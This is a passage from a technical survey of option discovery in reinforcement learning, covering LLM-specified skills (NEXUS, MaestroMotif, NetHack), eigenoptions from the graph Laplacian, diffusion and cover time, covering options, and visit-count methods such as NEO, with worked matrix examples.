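| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 1,956 | 102% |

PPO and PQN mostly learned to shoot enemies, which earns points without making much progress towards rescuing divers. When Emunds and colleagues removed the enemies, which should make the game easier, both scored nothing. NEXUS with fixed rules scored about four times as much as it did in the normal game, because under its rules it collected divers whenever there were no enemies to fight.

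BlendRL collected more divers than NEXUS and did far better without enemies, and both BlendRL and NUDGE got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the detailed rules people had written for those methods. Many of the differences are uncertain. For example, the neural version averaged 1,889 in Kangaroo, with a standard deviation of 1,771.

In another test, a single PQN network received the reward of whichever skill the rules selected at that moment, so it had the same rules and rewards as NEXUS but no separate skills. It learned some of the skills but did not coordinate them, and scored much lower than NEXUS.

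The NEXUS agent received the positions of all objects directly from the game, so it did not have to recognise them from pixels. For Seaquest and Kangaroo, the language model GPT-4o read the game's manual and proposed skills, reward functions and rules. The researchers then cut the number of skills in each game from four to three and changed every reward function. In Seaquest, GPT-4o's code estimated the number of divers aboard as six minus the number of divers in view, so any diver off the screen would have counted as rescued. The researchers replaced this estimate with the game's own counter. They also set the distances and oxygen levels at which the rules apply and reordered the rules. For Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they wrote all the rewards themselves.

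### Whether supplied subgoals can be general

Lintunen and Machado object that giving an agent its subgoals assumes what the agent should discover. They write that such a method is "only as general as the subgoals it is given". The objection applies most clearly to h-DQN, whose object detector worked for one game. The meta-controller could also choose goals only from the objects the detector found, so the agent could not make a useful place its goal if there was no object there.

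Language models weaken the objection by making specification cheap. Writing MaestroMotif's policy for a new task takes about 9,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), which cost under three cents at the price Klissarov and colleagues quote. MaestroMotif used the same five skills for nine tasks. In a survey, Klissarov and colleagues add that knowledge stored in a language model can offset some of the effort of discovering structure.

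However, this saving applies only to combining skills that already exist. The agent still had to learn policies for the five skills by reinforcement learning, and a task that needs a sixth would require a new description, a new reward and more training. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge in *MaestroMotif* that some tasks may have no good solution using the available skills, so the designer has to anticipate which ones the agent will need. The language model also needs information about the domain. NetHack and Atari games have manuals and guides, but a new factory or an unfamiliar robot may not. Someone also has to check what the model writes, as NEXUS shows, although GPT-4o was already an old model when that paper appeared and a current one would probably need fewer corrections.

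A designer can also give the agent a way to work around missing skills. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 NetHack skills as readable Python programs, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range, and let language models choose among them. GPT-5, a much stronger model than the Llama agent in *MaestroMotif*, reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games with the skills and in 3% when it had to choose every keystroke.

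Across 14 language models, the skills nearly tripled progress through the game, from 0.69% to 1.98%, and cut the average cost of a game from $4.35 to $0.59. With both skills and primitive actions, progress was almost as high, at 1.88%, but a game cost $1.36. When two smaller models were then trained with reinforcement learning, the combination gave the largest gains in dungeon depth, 8.6 times those of primitive actions alone, compared with 7.2 times for skills alone. Cupiał and colleagues also removed one group of skills at a time, which generally hurt agents less if they still had primitive actions. In some games, these agents used primitive actions to get out of a situation that no remaining skill could handle, then went back to skills.

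## Eigenoptions: options from the graph Laplacian

The skills of the NetHack and Atari agents came from someone who knew the game, whereas eigenoptions are computed from a graph of which states lead to which. An algorithm finds the main directions in which this graph extends, and each option moves the agent along one of them. The algorithm needs no task reward or list of places worth reaching.

### The state graph and its Laplacian

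The map is a state graph like the one Q-Cut builds, except that its edges have no direction. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of states that share an edge and a 0 everywhere else. The degree matrix $D$ has the number of edges at each state on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - A$$

The entries of $A$ can also be weights. Lintunen and Machado, for instance, weight each edge by how directly the environment's dynamics connect the two states.

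A small example is enough to show how the Laplacian works. Six states form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, and a single edge between 3 and 4 joins them, like a doorway between two tiny rooms. The Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\ -1&2&-1&0&0&0\\ -1&-1&3&-1&0&0\\ 0&0&-1&3&-1&-1\\ 0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\ 0&0&0&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose every state $x$ has some number $f(x)$. Multiplying $L$ by this list of numbers gives, at each state, the sum of its differences from its neighbours. Multiplying the result by $f$ again gives a single number, the sum of the squared differences across all the edges:

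$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{edges } x\text{–}y} \left(f(x) - f(y)\right)^2$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $f$, not all zero, that $L$ only multiplies by a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, so $Lf = \lambda f$. If the squares of the numbers in $f$ add up to 1, then $f^\top L f = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue equals the total squared change across the edges. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore has nearly equal values at neighbouring states. The next table gives four of the six eigenvectors in the example, with only one for the eigenvalue 3, which occurs three times.

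| Eigenvalue | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| $(5-\sqrt{17})/2 \approx 0.44$ | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| $(5+\sqrt{17})/2 \approx 4.56$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.66 | 0.66 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector has the same value everywhere. All the other eigenvectors are at right angles to this one, so the values in each add up to zero, with some positive and others negative. The second eigenvector, which has the second-smallest eigenvalue, changes sign with as little total change across edges as possible. A change inside a well-connected region adds more to the total than the same change at a bottleneck, because it is spread across more edges. In the example, the single edge between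 3 and 4 accounts for about 0.27 of the total of 0.44, and the remaining 0.17 is spread over four edges inside the triangles. If no edge joined the triangles, the values could be positive in one and negative in the other without changing across any edge, and the second eigenvalue would also be 0.

Cutting the graph where the second eigenvector changes sign separates the two triangles. Some algorithms that search for bottlenecks use the eigenvector this way, as Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey.

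Eigenvalues can also be read as rates. Suppose the numbers are temperatures and heat flows along each edge in proportion to the difference between its ends. A pattern shaped like an eigenvector then keeps its shape and fades at the rate $\lambda$. In the example, a difference between the two triangles fades at the rate 0.44, and a difference between states 1 and 2 fades at the rate 3, about seven times as fast. An agent that moves at random spreads through a state graph in much the same way, mixing quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. According to *Proto-Value Networks* (2023), each eigenvector corresponds to one time scale of this diffusion.

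### Proto-value functions

Researchers first used these eigenvectors to represent values, and only later to build options. *Proto-Value Functions* (Mahadevan, 2005) proposed writing a value function as a weighted sum of the smoothest eigenvectors, $V = \alpha_1 e_1 + \dots + \alpha_k e_k$, so that an agent only has to learn the $k$ weights. These eigenvectors, called proto-value functions, depend on the state graph and not on the reward, so an agent can compute them by exploring at random before it has any task.

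The idea works because value functions are usually smooth on the state graph too. A state's value depends on the values of the states one step away, so neighbours tend to have similar values. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be close on a floor plan but have very different values. An eigenvector of the state graph can also differ greatly between them, because no edge joins them.

Mahadevan tested this in a three-room grid with 1,260 states, where the only reward was 10 for reaching the goal. A sum of 10 proto-value functions recognisably resembled the optimal value function, and a sum of 20 was fairly accurate. In a 20-by-20 grid, proto-value functions also had a far smaller error than a hand-coded alternative that built the value function from powers of the state's number.

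The quality of the eigenvectors depends on the graph, and *Representation Learning on Graphs* (2019) warns that a graph built from limited samples may not reflect the true state space. In its example, a measure of how much the value function changes across the graph was about 14,800 on a graph estimated from samples and 5,700 on an ideal weighted graph. The more a value function changes across a graph, the worse the graph's smoothest eigenvectors approximate it. Proto-value functions never became a popular way to represent values, but they proved useful for building options.

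### From an eigenvector to an option

Machado and colleagues observed in their 2017 paper that an eigenvector can also serve as a landscape for the agent to climb. They defined an intrinsic reward, the eigenpurpose, that pays the agent for every step uphill and charges it for every step downhill. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ and an eigenvector $e$, the reward is

$$r^e(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

This is the special case where the agent can tell all states apart. In general, the agent describes a state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the reward is $e^\top(\phi(s') - \phi(s))$.

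The eigenpurpose replaces the task's own reward, so finding the policy that maximises it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This problem is often easy because the agent receives a nonzero reward at almost every step, whereas an agent learning a subgoal option receives no reward until it reaches the subgoal.

The rest of the option follows from the same reward. Machado and colleagues add one action, terminate, whose value is always 0. Let $q^e(s,a)$ be the discounted sum of eigenpurpose rewards that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The option ends in every state where

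$$q^e(s,a) \le 0 \quad \text{for all primitive actions } a$$

because the agent has nothing more to gain there. The option can start in every other state. The eigenvector therefore determines the whole option triple once someone has chosen $\gamma$.

If $e$ is an eigenvector, then so is $-e$, and each sign gives an option. With the sign reversed, the second eigenvector of the six-state example is about (−0.46, −0.46, −0.26, 0.26, 0.46, 0.46). An agent in state 1 can move to 3, then 4, then 5, and receives rewards of about 0.20, 0.52 and 0.20. In state 5, moving back to 4 would give a reward of −0.20 and moving to 6 would give 0, so the option ends. This option can start in states 1 to 4, and it ends in 5 or 6. The original sign gives an option that can start in states 3 to 6 and ends in 1 or 2.

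The eigenoption earns its largest reward at the bottleneck but stops on the far side, whereas a doorway option would have stopped at state 3 or 4. Other eigenvectors can produce an option that stops at the bottleneck. For example, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in the table peaks at state 4, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its option leads there from every other state.

That option also shows how the discount factor affects where an option ends. From state 1, the agent must go down to state 3, for a reward of $-0.84$, before it can climb to state 4, for a reward of $1.31$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $-0.84 + 0.9 \times 1.31 \approx 0.34$, so the agent goes. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.64, the return is negative, and the option ends in states 1 and 2 as well as in state 4. A higher $\gamma$ therefore gives longer options, which cross valleys to reach the highest peak instead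 of ending on the nearest local one.

### Why every eigenoption ends somewhere

An option that never ended would permanently take control from the policy over options. Machado and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with an eigenoption if the number of states is finite and $\gamma$ is less than 1, because at least one state always satisfies the termination rule.

The idea of the proof is to rearrange the sum of rewards. Suppose the agent visits the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. Each value $e(s_n)$ then appears twice in the sum, once as a gain on arrival and once as a loss on departure, one step later and so with one more factor of $\gamma$. Collecting the terms gives

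$$\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n \left[e(s_{n+1}) - e(s_n)\right] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n e(s_{n+1}) \; - \; e(s_0)$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$ add up to 1, so the first term on the right is a weighted average of $e$ over the states the agent visits later, where an agent that stops counts as staying where it is. This average cannot exceed the highest value of $e$. If $s_0$ has that value, the right-hand side is at most zero whatever the agent does, so the option ends there.

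The same argument rules out endless loops when transitions are deterministic. An option that never ended would eventually repeat a cycle of states. At the state with the highest value in the cycle, the average of all later values would be no higher than the current value, so the option would have ended there.

The proof depends on the reward being a difference. If the agent earned $e(s')$ instead, it could stay at a peak of $e$ and collect a positive reward at every step, so it would have no reason to stop. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is not clear how such a reward could provide a natural place to stop.

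### The options that come out of three grids

The 2017 paper tests eigenoptions in an open room of 10 by 10 cells, an I-shaped maze, and the four-room grid. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, and it has the full state graph. Options from the smallest eigenvalues come first, because their eigenvectors vary most slowly and so describe the grid at the largest scale.

In the open room, the first options take the agent to places such as the corners, although the room has no doorways that a bottleneck method could find. In the maze, they take it along the corridor. In the four-room grid, the second eigenvector is highest in one outer corner and lowest in the diagonally opposite one, so its two options take the agent across the whole grid in opposite directions. The fifth eigenoption is the first that ends at a doorway.

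Later eigenoptions tend to be shorter because eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues have more peaks, closer together. In the open room, the fourth eigenoption ended about twice as often as the second. The average length of the eigenoptions in the 2021 article's four-room grid showed the same downward trend.

For the grids, Machado and colleagues used the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2}$, which scales each entry according to the number of edges at the two states. Its smallest eigenvalue is also 0, but the matching eigenvector is not constant. Its value at each state is proportional to the square root of that state's number of edges, so even this eigenvector has higher values for the agent to move towards. In the six-state example, the second eigenvector gives the same pair of options with either Laplacian.

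### Diffusion time

Machado and colleagues introduced diffusion time to measure, without choosing a task, whether a set of options helps exploration. It is the expected number of decisions an agent choosing at random needs to get from one state to another, averaged over all pairs of states. When diffusion time is low, such an agent is likely to reach any given state.

A computer can calculate it exactly on a small grid. For a goal state $g$, let $h(s)$ be the expected number of decisions needed to reach $g$ from $s$. Then $h(g) = 0$, and for every other state

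$$h(s) = 1 + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, h(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that one random choice among the available actions and options takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. Solving these equations for every possible goal and averaging the results gives the diffusion time.

In the six-state example, an agent with only primitive actions has a diffusion time of 9.8. Adding the two options from the second eigenvector lowers it to about 6.1, assuming that one always ends in state 5 and the other in state 1. The gain varies by state. The average number of decisions needed to reach state 1, where an option ends, falls from 11.8 to 3.2, but for the neighboring state 2 it falls only to 8.7. State 3, at the bottleneck, takes slightly more decisions to reach, 6.2 instead of 5.8, because the options carry the agent through it without stopping.

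Diffusion time is measured in decisions, so an option that lasts twenty steps counts as one decision, and the states it passes through do not count as reached. It therefore doesn't reflect how long options take or what the agent could learn while they run.

In the larger grids, the first few eigenoptions made diffusion time longer than it was with primitive actions alone, but adding enough of them made it much shorter. The initial increase resembles what Jong and colleagues found with doorway options in 2008. The 2021 article explains that an eigenoption can start almost anywhere, so an agent with only a few of them keeps landing in the same few end states. A few other states become almost impossible to reach, which makes the average diffusion time over all pairs of states very large but affects the median much less.

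Machado and colleagues compared eigenoptions with options that each led to a randomly chosen cell of the four-room grid, adding the random options in 24 random sequences. Most sequences made the diffusion time several orders of magnitude longer until the agent had an option to nearly every cell. The agent needed far fewer eigenoptions to overcome this slowdown, which suggests that the destinations, order and differing lengths of options matter as well as their number.

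### Why options that help planning can hurt exploration

Machado and colleagues also tested doorway options in the four-room grid, with one option per room that led to the nearest doorway. On their own, these options lengthened the diffusion time, although doorway options had sped up planning in the same layout in 1999.

The difference comes from how the agent uses its choices. A planner compares every choice in every state and keeps the best, so an option that leads the wrong way adds some computation but never gets picked. An agent that explores at random picks bad options as often as good ones. With only doorway options, it keeps going back and forth between doorways and seldom reaches an outer corner.

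Machado and colleagues conclude that options for exploration must be available in many places, so that the agent can take one after another, and must differ in length, so that it can move both short and long distances. Eigenoptions meet both conditions. The early ones take the agent from room to room, and the later ones move it around inside a room.

### Learning a task with eigenoptions

Better exploration should help an agent find a reward sooner. In the 2017 test, the agent started in the bottom left corner and received a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. It chose uniformly at random among primitive actions and options, and Q-learning estimated values for only the primitive actions from this experience. Episodes lasted 100 steps. The agent learned for 250 episodes in the open room and the maze and for 500 in the four-room grid, and the results are averages over 100 trials.

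Eigenoptions improved final performance except in some cases where the agent had only a few. The best results came with 64 options, two from each of 32 eigenvectors, although performance did not depend much on the exact number. The same 64 options were also tested on several other pairs of start and goal cells in the four-room grid, and in almost all of them the agent with eigenoptions beat the one with only primitive actions. It also beat the agent with doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but their performance was closer when the goal was near one. No run with options leading to 64 randomly chosen destinations was competitive.

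A few eigenoptions can also help when the agent uses them rarely. In 2021, Machado and colleagues had the agent take the action it currently estimated to be best 95% of the time and choose at random among primitive actions and options the other 5%. While an option ran, the agent also updated the values of the primitive actions it took. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning in the task they show in detail, and they did not hurt in any of ten tasks with random start and goal cells. A few options did hurt in 2017, but that agent made all its decisions at random, so an option could interrupt it far more often.

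The designer still has to choose how many eigenoptions to use, because the method does not set a number. Each eigenvector gives two, so there can be up to twice as many eigenoptions as states.

In these experiments the agent used options only to gather experience and never learned the value of choosing one. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, had the agent also learn option values, which it updated after every step by intra-option learning. They computed the options in advance from a related matrix, the successor representation, whose eigenvectors are equivalent to the Laplacian's when moves are reversible and deterministic. The agent had 6 eigenoptions in a four-room grid and 24 in a nine-room grid. In nearly all the layouts they tried, the agent with option values reached the goal faster than one that used the same options only for exploration, and faster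 than one that learned values for doorway options.

Kotamreddy and Machado then separated exploration from credit assignment. During learning, the agent could take only primitive actions, but it updated the values of all the options that would have taken the same action. After each episode, they tested how quickly it reached the goal when it could also use the options. At first, credit reached eigenoptions much sooner than doorway options. Later, the agent with eigenoptions tended to keep taking suboptimal routes for longer. Kotamreddy and Machado attribute this to doorway options being part of the optimal policy, since any route between rooms must go through a doorway. An eigenoption may carry the agent past the place where it should have turned.

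### Finding the eigenvectors from observed transitions

The experiments so far gave the algorithm the whole state graph. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only the transitions it has seen, and in a large environment it may never see the same state twice. The 2017 paper therefore includes a method that does not build the adjacency matrix.

The agent keeps a table $T$, the incidence matrix, with one row for each distinct transition. The row for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$. If the agent can tell every state apart, $\phi(s)$ has a 1 in the place for $s$ and zeros elsewhere, so the row has −1 in the column for the old state, 1 in the column for the new state and 0 in the rest. In the six-state example, the row for the step from 3 to 4 is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). The example has seven edges, each crossed in both directions, so $T$ has 14 rows.

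The algorithm then computes the singular value decomposition of this table, $T = U\Sigma V^\top$. This is a standard way of splitting any matrix into a set of directions and their sizes, and the columns of $V$ are always the eigenvectors of $T^\top T$. Machado and colleagues proved that

$$T^\top T = 2L$$

if the table contains each possible transition exactly once, so the columns of $V$ are also the eigenvectors of the Laplacian.

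The diagonal and off-diagonal entries show why. The diagonal entry of $T^\top T$ for a state is the sum of the squares in its column, which equals the number of rows that involve that state. State 3 has three edges, each with two directions, so its entry is 6, twice its entry in $L$. The off-diagonal entry for two states is the dot product of their columns. Only transitions between the two states contribute, each adding $1 \times -1 = -1$. States 3 and 4 have one transition in each direction, so their entry is −2, again twice the entry in $L$. Pairs with no edge between them get 0.

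Multiplying $T$ by an eigenvector $e$ gives the change in $e$ along each recorded transition, which is the eigenpurpose reward for that step. The squares of these changes sum to $2\lambda$, so the eigenvectors with the smallest $\lambda$ are the smoothest over the agent's own experience. The decomposition finds them without building the state graph.

The method skips repeated transitions because otherwise a step that the agent took a hundred times would count as a hundred edges. It recovers the eigenvectors of the plain Laplacian $D - A$, whereas Machado and colleagues used the normalised Laplacian for the grids.

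The table's main advantage is that it still works when the agent cannot list the states. If $\phi(s)$ is a list of features, $T$ has one column per feature however many states there are, and each column of $V$ still defines an eigenpurpose. Machado and colleagues used this version to find options in Atari games from the 1,024 bits of the console's memory. The proof does not cover this case, and they note that it is no longer clear whether the directions with the smallest eigenvalues should come first.

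Even in a small grid, the table contains only transitions that the agent has made. If an agent in the left-hand triangle of the example never steps from 3 to 4, its eigenvectors describe only that triangle, and none of its options leads through the bottleneck. The plain Laplacian also does not record how often the agent has visited each state, so an eigenoption may take it to a state it has already visited many times. *Novel Exploration via Orthogonality* (Theophilou and Simsek, 2025) modifies the Laplacian so that its eigenvectors lead from often-visited states to rarely visited ones, including in environments with one-way transitions. This method outperformed eigenoptions across a large collection of environments in tests where the agent had to build its representation as it explored.

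## Covering options: choosing options to shorten exploration

Machado and colleagues built eigenoptions and then measured how they affected exploration, finding that the first few made it harder. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019), Jinnai, Park and colleagues instead first chose a measure of how hard an environment is to explore, then looked for the options that would lower it most.

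### Cover time

The measure of exploration is cover time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state at least once, counted from the worst starting state. The walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring state at each step. It represents an agent that has not yet found any reward and so has no reason to prefer one action to another. A walk that has visited every state has also visited the goal, wherever it is, so the expected number of steps to reach any goal is at most the cover time.

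A random walk in a corridor of ten cells takes 81 steps on average to get from one end to the other. From a middle cell, it takes 20 steps on average to reach either end and 81 more to reach the opposite one, so the cover time is 101. Adding an option at each end that takes the agent to the other end, and counting that option as one step, turns the corridor into a ring and reduces the cover time to 45.

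Testing every possible set of options this way would take far too long. Jinnai and colleagues write that finding the set that minimises cover time is probably NP-hard, although nobody has proved it. Adding options can also lengthen the cover time. For example, if options densely connect the states in one half of a long corridor, a random walk takes much longer to reach the far end of the other half because it keeps returning to the densely connected half.

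Jinnai and colleagues therefore work with an upper bound, which follows from a result that Andrei Broder and Anna Karlin published in 1989:

$$\text{cover time} \;\lesssim\; \frac{n^2}{\lambda_2}\,\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, and $\lesssim$ means that the bound holds up to a factor that approaches 1 as the graph grows. The value $\lambda_2$ is the second smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian $\mathcal{L}$, not of the plain Laplacian $L$. The bound uses $\mathcal{L}$ because the random walk's transition matrix, $D^{-1}A$, has eigenvalues equal to 1 minus those of $\mathcal{L}$. A bottleneck makes $\lambda_2$ small and the bound large.

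The bound is loose. Ignoring the correction factor for small graphs, it is about 3,800 steps for the ten-cell corridor and about 1,200 once the options join the ends. It can still guide the choice of options because it falls when the true cover time does. Jinnai and colleagues checked this on 100 random graphs of ten states, all with the same number of edges. Graphs with a larger second eigenvalue tended to have shorter cover times, and a random agent tended to incur lower costs in reaching its goal in graphs with shorter cover times.

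### Joining the two most distant states

An option that starts in one state and ends in another adds an edge to the state graph. The algorithm adds the edge that should raise the second eigenvalue most:

1. Compute the second eigenvector of the state graph's Laplacian.
2. Find the states where it has its highest and lowest values, and create two options, one in each direction between them. Each follows a shortest path.
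3. Add the new edge to the graph, and repeat until there are enough options.

The second eigenvector places each state on a line, with neighbours close together. The states at the two ends are the farthest apart in terms of how the graph connects them.

In the six-state example, the second eigenvector is tied for highest in states 1 and 2 and for lowest in states 5 and 6, so several choices are equally good. One is to join 1 and 5, which raises the second eigenvalue of $L$ from about 0.44 to 1 and that of $\mathcal{L}$ from about 0.20 to 0.42. The second eigenvector of the new graph is about (0.29, 0.58, 0.29, −0.29, −0.29, −0.58), with its extremes at states 2 and 6. Joining these two states raises the second eigenvalue of $L$ to 2 and gives every state a direct link to the other triangle.

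Eigenoptions would use a different eigenvector in the second round, because their eigenvectors all come from the original graph and each must be at right angles to the ones before it. The next eigenvalue in the example is 3, and in every eigenvector that belongs to it, the values within each triangle add up to zero. These eigenvectors contrast states inside a triangle, so they do little to connect the two triangles. Jinnai and colleagues argue that the right-angle constraint is useful for representing states but has no known benefit for exploration. Their method also needs only one eigenvector per round, which can be computed quickly even for very large graphs.

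They prove that each round raises the second eigenvalue by at least

$$F = \frac{(v_i - v_j)^2}{6/(\lambda_3 - \lambda_2) + 3/2}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the highest and lowest values of the second eigenvector and $\lambda_3$ is the third eigenvalue. For the first edge in the six-state example, $F$ is about 0.22, and the actual rise is 0.56.

The guarantee holds only if no other eigenvector shares the second eigenvalue. On a square grid, the left-to-right and top-to-bottom patterns have the same eigenvalue, so no single new edge can raise it. The proof also has a gap, because $F$ comes from a 2006 result by Arpita Ghosh and Stephen Boyd about the plain Laplacian $L$, whereas the bound on cover time uses the normalised Laplacian $\mathcal{L}$. A new edge never lowers the second eigenvalue of $L$, but it can lower that of $\mathcal{L}$. For example, in a star with one centre and three outer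 states, the second eigenvalue of each matrix is 1. Adding an edge between two outer states leaves that of $L$ at 1 but reduces that of $\mathcal{L}$ to about 0.77. The proof therefore does not quite establish that every new option tightens the bound, so the case for the method depends more on the experiments.

### Covering options against eigenoptions

Jinnai and colleagues first gave each method the complete state graph and let it add eight options. These are the results for the four-room grid:

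| Options | Second eigenvalue | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Covering options shortened the cover time by 39%, and eigenoptions shortened it by 36%. Most of the benefit therefore came from joining distant states, and choosing more carefully which states to join added little.

To keep the comparison simple, each eigenoption ran only from the state with the highest value of an eigenvector to the state with the lowest, or the reverse. Ordinary eigenoptions can start almost anywhere, which is a large part of why Machado and colleagues thought them useful for exploration.

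The agents then learned tasks by Q-learning in six environments: two grids, a larger maze, a taxi task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, and a race track where the agent controls the car's velocity. In the maze and on the race track, the methods were not given a state graph and used 100 trajectories of random behaviour instead. Covering options matched or outperformed eigenoptions in every environment, but the learning curves average only five runs. Extra options helped less and less in the four-room grid, as the theory predicts, because the first few edges raise the second eigenvalue most.

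In these tests the options existed before learning began, so the curves leave out the work of finding them. Jinnai and colleagues also ran a harder version in which the agent added options while it learned, four at a time at regular intervals, up to a total of 32, and trained their policies on its own past experience. This agent learned faster than one with only primitive actions. In the maze, it reliably found a goal that the other agent never found.

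### What the point-to-point form costs

Each covering option can start in only one state and end in only one state. In a small grid, an agent occasionally passes through the start state, but in a large environment it may never do so. If positions and speeds vary continuously, the chance of reaching exactly either state is practically zero.

Like diffusion time, cover time counts decisions, not primitive actions. In the ten-cell corridor, the option between the ends takes nine primitive actions, so the saving in primitive actions is smaller than the fall in cover time from 101 to 45.

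Finally, the objective ignores the task, treating every state as a possible goal and a random agent as the worst case. This suits an agent that knows nothing yet or will face many tasks in the same environment. But once the agent has found a reward, the most remote state may be useless to it, and the method cannot favor options nearer the reward. Jinnai and colleagues accept this because methods that build options from rewards cannot build any until the agent finds a reward.

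### Deep covering options

*Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Covering Options* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single states with regions. A neural network $f$ estimates a state's value on the second eigenvector, so the method needs no state graph. Training makes $f$ change as little as possible along the transitions the agent has observed. A penalty keeps the average of $f$ near 0 and the average of its square near 1, since otherwise a constant function would minimize the change.

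The option ends in any state where $f$ is below a threshold, such as the 10th percentile of the values in the agent's experience, and can start in any other state. Its policy maximises the reward $f(s) - f(s')$ for a step from $s$ to $s'$, which is an eigenpurpose with the sign reversed. The agent adds the option to its choices and gathers more experience, from which the network learns a new $f$.

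This should direct the agent to places it seldom visits. If most of its experience comes from around the starting point, $f$ can average near 0 and its square near 1 only if $f$ is close to 0 there and far from 0 in the few states beyond. But $-f$ satisfies the training objective just as well as $f$, so the rarely visited states may have either the lowest or the highest values of $f$. The published algorithm always chooses the states with low values.

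Jinnai and colleagues tested the method in three simulated robot tasks and in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball past obstacles and through narrow passages. For each new Pinball option, they collected 100 trajectories of 1,000 random steps. With primitive actions alone, the ball rarely got through the corridor. With one option available in half of the trajectories, it got through consistently, and each further option reached deeper into the maze.

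In Pinball, the agent with options earned clearly more reward than one without, and almost as much as an agent that had spent the same number of extra episodes practising with the task's reward. The size of the region where options end had little effect. With thresholds of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, the average reward was between 2.5 and 3.2, and the differences were smaller than the variation within each setting.

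| Task | Options found before learning | Options found during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| PointFall (push a block into a chasm to make a bridge) | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| PointMaze (go around a U-shaped corridor) | Small gain | Clear gain |
| PointPush (push a block out of the way) | Small gain | No major gain |

An agent with only primitive actions can easily solve PointPush, so options helped little there. Jinnai and colleagues also compared their method with DIAYN, which trains a set of skills to be as easy to tell apart as possible. DIAYN helped in Pinball, though less than deep covering options did, and it did not beat primitive actions in the three robot tasks. This is probably because DIAYN ignores how states connect, so its skills can differ from one another without reaching remote states.

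There is less evidence from experiments with pixel inputs. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar, Jinnai and colleagues plotted where the character stood when the options ended. The positions covered different parts of the screen, and unlike in earlier work on eigenoptions in Atari games, nobody had to remove useless options by hand. They did not report game scores. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, still described methods of this family as mostly limited to small environments, where a computer can write out the Laplacian and decompose it.

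### Adding visit counts to the Laplacian

Like an eigenoption, a covering option may lead to a remote region that the agent already knows well. Theophilou and Simsek's Novel Exploration via Orthogonality (NEO) addresses this by adding each state's visit count to a modified Laplacian.

A simplified matrix, $L + N$, shows why this works. $N$ has the visit count $n(x)$ of each state $x$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a list of values $f$,

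$$f^\top (L+N) f = \sum_{\text{edges } x\text{–}y} \left(f(x)-f(y)\right)^2 + \sum_x n(x)\, f(x)^2$$

Among vectors whose squared values add up to 1, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue makes this total smallest. It stays near 0 in often-visited states, where a large value would add more to the total, and rises in the others. Suppose that in the six-state example the agent has visited each state in the left triangle three times and each state in the right triangle once. The smallest eigenvalue is then about 1.21, and its eigenvector is about (0.04, 0.04, 0.12, 0.48, 0.61, 0.61), with values rising from the left triangle to the right. Without the counts, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue would be constant and give no direction.

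An agent that climbs these values also cannot get stuck in a familiar state. Because $f$ is an eigenvector, the differences between a state and its neighbours satisfy

$$\sum_{y \text{ next to } x} \left(f(x) - f(y)\right) = (\lambda - n(x))\, f(x)$$

All the values of this eigenvector are positive. If the agent has visited $x$ more than $\lambda$ times, the right-hand side is negative, so at least one neighbour has a higher value than $x$. In the example, this holds for all three states on the left.

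Theophilou and Simsek prove a guarantee of this kind for NEO. The smoothest eigenvectors with real eigenvalues below certain thresholds always lead towards novel states, and their highest and lowest values fall in the most novel regions. The guarantee also covers graphs with one-way transitions, whereas the theory of covering options assumes every edge works in both directions. NEO also outperformed covering options in the tests where it beat eigenoptions. As Lintunen and Machado note, it uses the task's reward to learn when to use each option, updating an option's value when the option ends.

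### Extending visit counts to pixels

NEO needs exact eigenvectors and a count for every state, which is impractical in a video game because almost every screen is new. In 2026, Priyesh Vijayan, Élodie Côté-Gauthier and colleagues adapted it to pixels as Hierarchical Novel Eigen Options (HNEO). A neural network estimates the eigenvectors using a training objective that gives more weight to novel observations, and approximate counts replace exact ones. The agent learns from many copies of the game running in parallel.

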